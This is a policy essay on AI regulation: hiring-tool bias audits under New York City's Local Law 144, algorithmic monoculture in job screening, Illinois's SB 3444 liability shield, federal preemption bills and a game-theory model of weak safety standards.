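If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule helps them decide whom to investigate, but it does not settle whether anyone broke the law.

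### Where structural harm drops out

Local Law 144 audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites research that traces this narrow list partly to industry lobbying. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants. Elsewhere, California's SB 53 covers deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to consider four risks but leaves discrimination to their judgement. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits and regulations concentrate on consequential uses such as hiring, so stereotyping in everyday chatbot conversations gets less attention.

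Severity thresholds, such as the roughly 50 casualties from a single incident in SB 53, suit harms that happen all at once. Local Law 144 has no threshold. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and still comply with that law, though it might be violating others.

The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for the audit company Holistic AI, argued that this measure can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The reported ratio is 1, which means equal rates. But if men have 18 of the top 20 scores and the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio of women to men interviewed is 2 ÷ 18, or about 0.11.

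Most rules also have assessors examine one system at a time. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University calls this component-by-component analysis and compares it to blaming a levee for a flood. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Making each component less hazardous does not guarantee less harm, because harm comes from how the components interact. Local Law 144 doesn't define which component to audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the auditor may test the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it.

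The regulated company usually supplies the evidence. There is a practical case for this, since developers and employers have the data and expertise, and few public agencies could replace them. But the Knight essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that routines built for efficiency can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. This can happen without any dishonesty. For example, a company can't tell an auditor what happened to the applicants it rejected if it never assigned anyone to find out.

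Finally, a bias audit does not measure how well a tool finds people who can do the job, so a tool that picked applicants at random would pass. It also does not examine what the system is for. Deepak P. wants companies to disclose the objectives they build into a system, such as efficiency or profit. Software that found the lowest wage each gig worker would accept might treat every racial group alike and never malfunction, so an auditor who could check only for bias and errors would have nothing to report. Legislators can object to a system's purpose, as the EU did when it banned certain uses in Article 5 of the AI Act, but they have done so only for a short list of uses.

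### One tool and ten employers

The result of an assessment can depend heavily on whether assessors look at one employer or many. For example, a hiring tool might select 100 of 500 applicants from group A and 85 of 500 from group B. The selection rates are 20% and 17%, so the impact ratio for group B is 0.17 ÷ 0.20 = 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. The difference isn't statistically significant either, because the usual test gives a score of about 1.2, below the conventional threshold of 1.96.

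Now suppose that ten employers use the tool with the same selection rates, and that the same 1,000 people apply to all ten. Each employer refuses 80% of group A. If the ten decisions are independent, like ten rolls of a die, the chance that an applicant from group A is refused everywhere is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If the ten decisions are identical, the first refusal settles all the others and the chance is 0.8.

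| | Independent decisions | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio in each employer's audit | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Group A applicants refused by all ten | 11% | 80% |
| Group B applicants refused by all ten | 16% | 83% |
| People, out of 1,000, whom at least one employer selects | About 870 | 185 |

All ten employers would publish the same reassuring audit in both cases. Telling the cases apart would require following individual applicants from one employer to the next, which no single employer can do. Small gaps also compound. In this calculation, members of group B are about 45% more likely than members of group A to be refused by all ten employers, even when the employers decide independently.

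### Algorithmic monoculture

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined algorithmic monoculture in 2021 as many decision-makers using the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues widened the term to include systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model. They called the likely result outcome homogenization, where the same people get the same answer from every decision-maker. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that this happens because most organisations can't afford to build their own systems and so buy from the same suppliers. It also cites an argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that systematic exclusion is unfair to the people excluded even when the algorithm is accurate overall.

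Real cases fall between the two columns of the table, and researchers now have some idea where. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. Machine-learning models turned each applicant's game results into a recommendation, and the researchers counted "do not recommend" as a rejection because employers seldom considered those applicants further.

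On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected exactly that share, independent decisions would have left about 3% of people who applied to four positions with no recommendation, and identical decisions would have left 42%. The actual figure was 10%. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but the researchers adjusted for that and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict, however many positions they applied to.

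The headline figure is that 4% of those who applied to ten positions were rejected by all ten. Only 522 people in the data applied to exactly ten, so that is about twenty people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly. The pattern is real, but one vendor's customers are a small part of the labour market. The effect would matter far more if a few vendors screened most applications.

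Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections may therefore be a feature of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which left the companies little to agree on. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters deciding independently would tend to reject the same weak candidates.

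In a more informative simulation, the same researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people cannot apply for every job. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had sought, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Applicants also had little chance to improve their game results, since pymetrics reused them for 330 days.

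The best argument against worrying about employers sharing an algorithm comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Raghavan had helped define the problem five years earlier. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. If they do share one, the first employer hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. In their smallest example, three candidates compete for two jobs, and each has a one in three chance of missing out whether the employers share a ranking (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or not (12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings).

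This is right about total employment, and it limits what we can conclude from the table above. The 80% in the table are people no recruiter considers at the first attempt. If the employers still had vacancies, they would lower their standards and consider more applicants. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm is easier to inspect and correct than ten. They argue that sharing one may or may not make it more likely that a whole racial group is shut out, depending on how biased the available algorithms are.

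But they also argue that shared hiring tools can concentrate rejections on the same people. When employers use different tools, one tool's mistake about a person is likely to lose them only one job, but when employers share a tool, the same mistake can lead to repeated rejections over months. Long unemployment damages health, savings and future prospects. A count of people out of work at a given moment would not show this harm.

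The pymetrics data also show how averages can hide disparities. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which is well within the four-fifths rule. But under American guidelines, discrimination is assessed job by job. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of them, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. In their example, a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still have equal overall rates for men and women.

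New York City's rules for Local Law 144 allow this kind of averaging. A vendor can pool data from many employers for an audit, and the city's own worked example appears to merge all of it. A pooled average does not record whether the same people were rejected each time, so an audit that relies on it does not measure monoculture.

### What happened under Local Law 144

A few months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

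It would be natural to conclude that nearly everyone was breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues say that nobody can know. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies can buy identical software, and only one of them will need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. An employer with no audit on its website might

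- not use such a tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that the law does not apply to it
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be keeping it private
- have told applicants by email or post instead
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, because outsiders cannot tell from a missing report whether an employer has broken the law. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools for New York jobs to comply, which might be a success or a failure depending on how fair its human recruiters are.

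Employers also had a good reason not to publish their audits. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or about $550,000 over a year, but publishing a bad impact ratio could help a federal investigator or a plaintiff win much more. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If the auditors are right, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

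Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and 53% of these contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted. The larger collection shows that some companies did publish unflattering results, but also that the results can mean little, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio might go if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, an assumption they accept is unlikely, and found that 70% of the ratios could have fallen below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

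Some audits had almost no connection with real hiring. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too few records of its own, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Several large employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to contain results from the same analysis. Readers could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

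Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

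Sources disagree about how far the law was to blame. Wright and colleagues wrote that it gave the department no power to start investigations without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these audits for employers, the comptroller found that the department could act on its own initiative but rarely did. The comptroller's version seems more likely, because the department cited a shortage of resources in its defence, not a lack of power. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

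WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner this year, and that the department now has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Better enforcement should fix the misdirected complaints and careless reviews, but it cannot set a pass mark or track applicants between employers, because the law requires neither.

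### Symbolic compliance and ritual audits

Social scientists had theories of symbolic compliance, in which an organisation meets a rule's formal requirements without achieving its purpose, long before anyone audited a hiring algorithm. The classic account is the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but did not specify much about what employers had to do. Many created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which were visible signs of respect for the law whether or not they changed who got hired. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers ended up helping to define what the law required of them.

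Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described something similar in *The Audit Society* (1997), his book on how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals and universities. Auditors can rarely observe quality directly, so they check whether an organisation has procedures for checking itself. Power thought that many audits had become rituals that reassured outsiders but gave them little information, and that when an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people usually responded by demanding more audits.

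Edelman's theory predicts that employers facing a vague law will adopt whatever visible structure looks like compliance, and that officials will gradually accept it as actual compliance. Power's theory predicts that auditors will measure what is easy to document and seldom fail anyone, and that bad news will lead to more auditing.

Edelman's theory does not fit the New York case very well. An audit report is just the sort of symbol that a company might display, yet few companies posted one on their websites, probably because it contained numbers that a plaintiff could use. Employers seem to have used the law's vagueness to avoid being covered by it instead. The theory fits better where companies did publish. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in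 each group.

Power's predictions fit the evidence better. Random test scores are a very clear example of ritual. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants, and they found no published case in which it had failed a tool. The comptroller's answer to poor auditing was closer checks on the audits, as Power would have expected. But audits that were only ritual would not have produced so many ratios below 0.8. Some auditors measured something real and some employers published the results, which gave journalists and researchers facts they would not otherwise have had.

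### Testing Deepak P.'s claim

Deepak P. claims that structural harm can pass as "safe AI" because it is often invisible and nothing has gone wrong in the usual sense. The pymetrics study is the closest thing so far to a test of this claim. The vendor was careful by the standards of its industry. It tried to remove bias from every model before release, outside researchers whom it funded confirmed this for the seven models they inspected, and its own staff published figures showing no differences that would normally prompt scrutiny. It also gave its data to independent researchers, with no right to veto what they wrote. These researchers still found adverse impact in about one in ten positions, and applicants whom the vendor's models repeatedly rejected.

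So Deepak P. is right that a system can pass respectable checks and still produce a pattern of harm that none of those checks would reveal. But the study leaves parts of the argument unproven. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate and may have a lawful explanation. The researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, or whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. The vendor also claimed that its tools were fair, which is a narrower claim than saying they were safe.

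The study gives less support to Deepak P.'s remedy, transparency. Deepak P. distinguishes three kinds: publishing a system's code and training data, publishing its objectives, and giving reasons for each decision. All three could help an applicant who suspects discrimination by one employer, but none would have revealed that thousands of people were getting the same answer from different companies. Bommasani and colleagues discovered this because one vendor held linked records for 156 employers and let outsiders study them. They recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to get such data, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

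### When the defences of narrow rules hold

Defenders of narrow safety rules can argue that they are enforceable. An inspector can measure the lead in a toy's paint but not whether the toy industry is good for children. A law against "structural harm" would invite disputes about its meaning, and companies would reasonably complain that they could not know how to obey it. This defence is sound when the rule depends on facts that a regulator can observe. Local Law 144 was narrow but still hard to enforce, because its scope depended on how much weight an employer privately gave to a score. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use the result. That would make the law cover more tools and be easier to enforce.

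Another defence is that other laws already deal with discrimination and working conditions, so a safety rule need not repeat them. This works if the other law covers the harm, somebody enforces it and the victim can get evidence. In the United States, President Trump issued an order against disparate impact cases in 2025. A federal memo of June 2026 then argued that enforcing disparate impact theory contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. Private plaintiffs are still suing. Mills describes *Mobley v. Workday*, which tests whether the vendor of a hiring tool can face discrimination claims, and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which tests whether scoring applicants brings a vendor under the law on consumer reports. California has meanwhile tightened its scrutiny of AI hiring tools, according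 to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026), so an applicant there can rely on other laws with more confidence than one in a state that leaves the matter to the federal government.

Almost everywhere, the law fails to protect people from being rejected by many employers at once. Discrimination law covers bad treatment based on race, sex, age and similar characteristics. Someone rejected by ten employers because the same model scored them poorly on a game has usually not been discriminated against in the legal sense. Federal agencies could not easily detect these repeated rejections either, because the workforce figures they collect from employers are anonymous totals that cannot be linked across companies.

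Defenders also say it is unfair to blame a rule for harms it never addressed. That is a fair defence of a law about weapons and cyberattacks, but it assumes that people know what the rule leaves out. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) notes that Local Law 144 is commonly known as the city's "AI Bias Law". When the law took effect, one news outlet told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required. Lawmakers can fairly say that they promised less, but a vendor who offers a compliant audit as proof that its tool is unbiased cannot.

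## What a company gains by complying with safety rules

A vendor that passes an audit has something to show its customers. Lawmakers can also offer benefits that count in court or with regulators:

- A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.
- A presumption of compliance means that officials treat a company as having met a legal duty unless somebody shows otherwise.
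- Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, frees a company from stricter state rules.

These benefits make sense when companies have to reduce harm to get them. If companies mainly have to publish documents, they can get the benefits without making anyone safer.

### The liability shield in Illinois SB 3444

Illinois considered an unusually generous safe harbour in 2026. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 that February. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model also had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways:

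- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, including crimes of recklessness or negligence.

A developer would have been protected only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release.

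Most accident claims are about negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Recklessness is much harder to prove, because it usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Under SB 3444, a developer that had published its documents and was negligent but not reckless would have owed nothing for a catastrophe.

The documents would not have been demanding. A protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, including an illustration of what the developer might do if a model reached a danger threshold. Developers could redact trade secrets and did not need an audit. They could also skip the documents for a new model if they did not reasonably foresee that it would differ materially from one they had already evaluated. They had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so a developer that neglected monitoring afterwards could arguably have kept its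 protection.

A developer with a similar protocol would also have qualified by agreeing to the safety requirements in the EU's Code of Practice, or by letting a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. OpenAI had already signed the Code and agreed to federal testing, so it could probably have qualified with little extra work.

### A hypothetical accident

Suppose a chemical plant puts an AI agent built on a frontier model in charge of its valves. The agent misreads a sensor and releases chlorine gas, which kills five people and seriously injures 115. No human is supervising the agent, and prosecutors could charge a human worker with a crime of negligence for the same act. The developer published its documents and followed its protocol, but it carelessly overlooked a test result that should have warned it.

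| Victims' claim | Under ordinary law | Under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Against the developer, for carelessness | Possible, if they can prove that carelessness caused the accident | Barred |
| Against the developer, for recklessness | Possible | Possible, if they can prove what the developer knew |
| Against the plant's owner | Possible | Possible, because the bill protected only developers |

The victims could still have sued the plant's owner, but a small company might not have had enough money or insurance to pay 120 claims.

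If the gas had injured 99 people and caused little property damage, the shield would not have applied. At $1 million per victim, the developer could have owed $99 million for harming 99 people and nothing for harming 120. A law meant to prevent catastrophes should not let a company owe less for a larger accident.

Two legal scholars also criticised the approach. Anat Lior of Drexel University said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that a company's state of mind typically does not matter in the law on highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called it "pretty indefensible".

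### OpenAI, Anthropic and the bill's failure

In April 2026, OpenAI supported SB 3444, a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer testified that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety" (PPC Land, 2026). In a statement reproduced by Tolomia (2026), the company said that approaches like the bill's would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. These arguments explain why OpenAI wanted a single set of rules, but not why a careless developer should be immune.

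Anthropic opposed the bill, telling Munis it was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because developers would still have been liable for recklessness and smaller accidents. Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

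Opponents also cited public opinion. Scott Wisor of Secure AI said 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll probably overstates how firmly voters had made up their minds, because Secure AI was campaigning against the bill and few people would favour an "exemption" described in those terms.

According to PPC Land, Cunningham himself soon thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping protection. OpenAI's public position had also changed by mid-April, when a spokesperson said the company would work with Illinois on a framework with penalties similar to California's and New York's. OpenAI then supported SB 315, the audit law that Illinois enacted, which contains no such protection. The company may have changed its mind, or may simply have backed the bill that was likely to pass.

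The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May. SB 3444 reached its committee deadline the next day, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official history of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote. SB 3261's child protections did not become part of SB 315.

SB 315 leaves an accident victim's legal position largely unchanged. State officials enforce the law, and individuals cannot sue under it, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. But the victims in the chlorine example could still sue the developer for ordinary negligence, even if it had fully complied with SB 315.

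### When a safe harbour is a fair exchange

Safe harbours in general are much easier to defend than SB 3444. Courts have barely begun to decide what counts as reasonable care in testing a frontier model. A developer that does its best could still lose a lawsuit years later because a jury thinks it should have run another test. If a safe harbour lists the required precautions, developers know what to do and have a strong reason to do it.

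Safe harbours can also encourage disclosure. In New York City, employers had reason to hide bias audits with unfavourable results because plaintiffs could use them in court. A company may look harder for faults and publish more of what it finds if it knows its test results will not be used as evidence against it.

In other dangerous industries, American law protects companies but also makes sure that victims get paid. Since the 1980s, people harmed by common vaccines have generally had to seek compensation from a federal programme, funded by a tax on vaccines, before they can sue the manufacturer. The Price-Anderson Act caps nuclear companies' liability but has them contribute to shared insurance pools. PPC Land notes that these pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. SB 3444 would have protected AI developers without creating any fund for victims.

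Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance. Insurers would then have to estimate the risks, and could charge careless developers more. Weil warned against copying the nuclear model directly, because nuclear regulators know fairly well which precautions prevent accidents and AI regulators do not. This is also a problem for AI safe harbours, since legislators cannot list sufficient precautions if nobody knows what they are.

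The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 commentary on a blueprint for frontier AI rules, argued that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, is what would give the other obligations consequences. It added that the blueprint stated liability only as a principle and left others the difficult work of turning it into a usable standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further and opposes even "a presumption against liability" for companies that comply with federal rules. This position seems too strict if the precautions are demanding and someone independent checks them, but it is sensible while developers write their own protocols.

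### Presumptions in Europe and Colorado

A presumption of compliance protects a company less than a safe harbour does, because officials can try to disprove it. The EU AI Act grants this presumption to high-risk systems that follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards published by the EU. If a hiring software vendor followed the relevant standard, a regulator who doubted that the product complied would have to show what was wrong with it. The standards are late, so companies have had little chance to use the presumption so far.

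Despite the European presumption, national authorities can order a vendor to fix or withdraw a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and victims can still sue. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, people injured by defective software do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If they show that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent their kind of injury, the court presumes that it was defective. Breaking the rules therefore hurts a company in court more than following them helps it. But the directive covers only injury, property damage and lost data, so a rejected job applicant cannot use it to claim compensation for the rejection.

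Colorado's 2024 law on AI and discrimination required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed that an employer had taken reasonable care if it had a risk management programme, assessed its system's impact and gave people the required notices. The state attorney general could still try to prove otherwise. A company that found and fixed a violation also had a defence if it followed a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

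Colorado's presumption was a reasonable way to make a vague duty usable, because an employer cannot guarantee that a tool will never discriminate but can look for problems and correct them. The danger was symbolic compliance of the kind Lauren Edelman described, since the statute itself would have given legal weight to policies and paperwork. But the presumption applied only when the attorney general enforced this law, so a rejected applicant could still have sued the employer under ordinary discrimination law.

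Colorado's original law never took effect, so it didn't show which of these would happen. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the presumption that went with it. It mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and explain unfavourable ones. Texas does have a similar defence in force for companies that follow a recognised risk framework.

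### Preemption and the bills in Congress

Freedom from stricter state laws could benefit a developer more than either a presumption or a safe harbour, because it would also cover future state laws. In a March 2026 policy framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would have let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

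Members of Congress have since proposed several bargains in which developers would accept federal safety duties. Some would also require states to give up some of their powers.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Effect on state laws | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Publish and follow safety frameworks, undergo audits and pay for outside assessments of their safeguards | Preempts laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Discussion draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
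| FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026) | Similar duties, which increase with the developer's size | Sets one national standard for catastrophic risk, with narrower preemption | Introduced but not passed |
| Senate draft (reported September 2026) | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks; the government could block unsafe ones | Overrides state AI laws | No text published when it was reported |
| SAFE AI Act (House outline, November 2026) | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents; the government could stop a dangerous model in an emergency | Lets states adopt stronger protections | Outline only |

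Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. Large developers would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Trahan's office explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that licensed private organisations would judge whether a developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Illinois auditors, by contrast,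 will only check whether a developer follows its own framework. The bill would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, up from $15 million.

In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists training requirements, evaluation standards and release conditions among the things states could not have regulated. For three years, no state could have passed a bill like SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. But the draft contained no liability shield like Illinois's, and Trahan's office said people could still bring product liability and other common-law claims. States could also have kept regulating the use of AI, including in hiring.

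Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and distinguished this from preempting other laws. Roll Call found no such distinction in the bill, and DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that its wording could preempt all three laws. The bill would have copied much of what the states had done but stopped them from improving on it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned a minimum standard into a maximum.

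The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan moved some way in that direction in July with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office, they say the bill would avoid a "patchwork of state regulations". Ripon Advance reports in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development, which the sponsors say will spare start-ups. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. But Americans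 for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still preempt state safeguards and gives whistleblowers nowhere to report violations.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the toughest duties, in a draft Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would owe a duty of care, and that the government could block a model's release unless a court overruled it. Developers would gain freedom from state AI laws in exchange for accepting a federal power stronger than anything a state has enacted.

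Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer propose a SAFE AI Act that would leave states free to pass stricter laws. Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Complying with the Act would therefore not exempt a developer from stricter state laws.

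Supporters of uniform rules have a strong argument that the federal government is more competent than the states to regulate frontier models. A federal agency with access to classified information can test whether a model helps people build weapons, which few state attorneys general could do. Developers also release the same model everywhere, so California's rules affect people in Ohio who can't vote for California's legislators. And fifty sets of reporting forms would take up safety staff's time without making any model safer.

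The worry about a patchwork is less convincing for the frontier laws that states have passed, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. If Congress had set California's 2025 law as a national ceiling, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement. The three-year limit in the June draft would have reduced this problem, but three years is a long time in AI, since no state legislator had proposed SB 1047 three years before the draft.

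### How a weak standard can lower safety

A rule can also benefit a company by making someone else responsible for safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this could make products less safe. Their model has a regulator and two companies. One company builds a general-purpose model, and the other, a specialist, adapts it into a product such as a hiring tool. They move in this order:

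1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to split the product's revenue.
3. The general developer decides how safe to make its model.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add.
5. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies divide the money.

In the simplest version, the companies' profits are

general developer = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

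specialist = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety of the general model and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. The general model's developer gets a share δ of the revenue, r is how much customers pay for each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and that the companies split the revenue equally. The formulas then give these results:

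| Minimum standard | General model's safety | Product's safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a standard, the specialist always adds 0.25 to the product's safety, however safe the general model is. If the general developer invests less in safety, the product is less safe and both companies earn less, so the general developer has a reason to invest.

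If the standard applies only to the specialist, the general developer loses that reason to invest in safety. It can do no safety work, knowing that the specialist must raise the product's safety to 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a tiny profit. The general developer saves the whole cost of its safety work, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been with no regulation.

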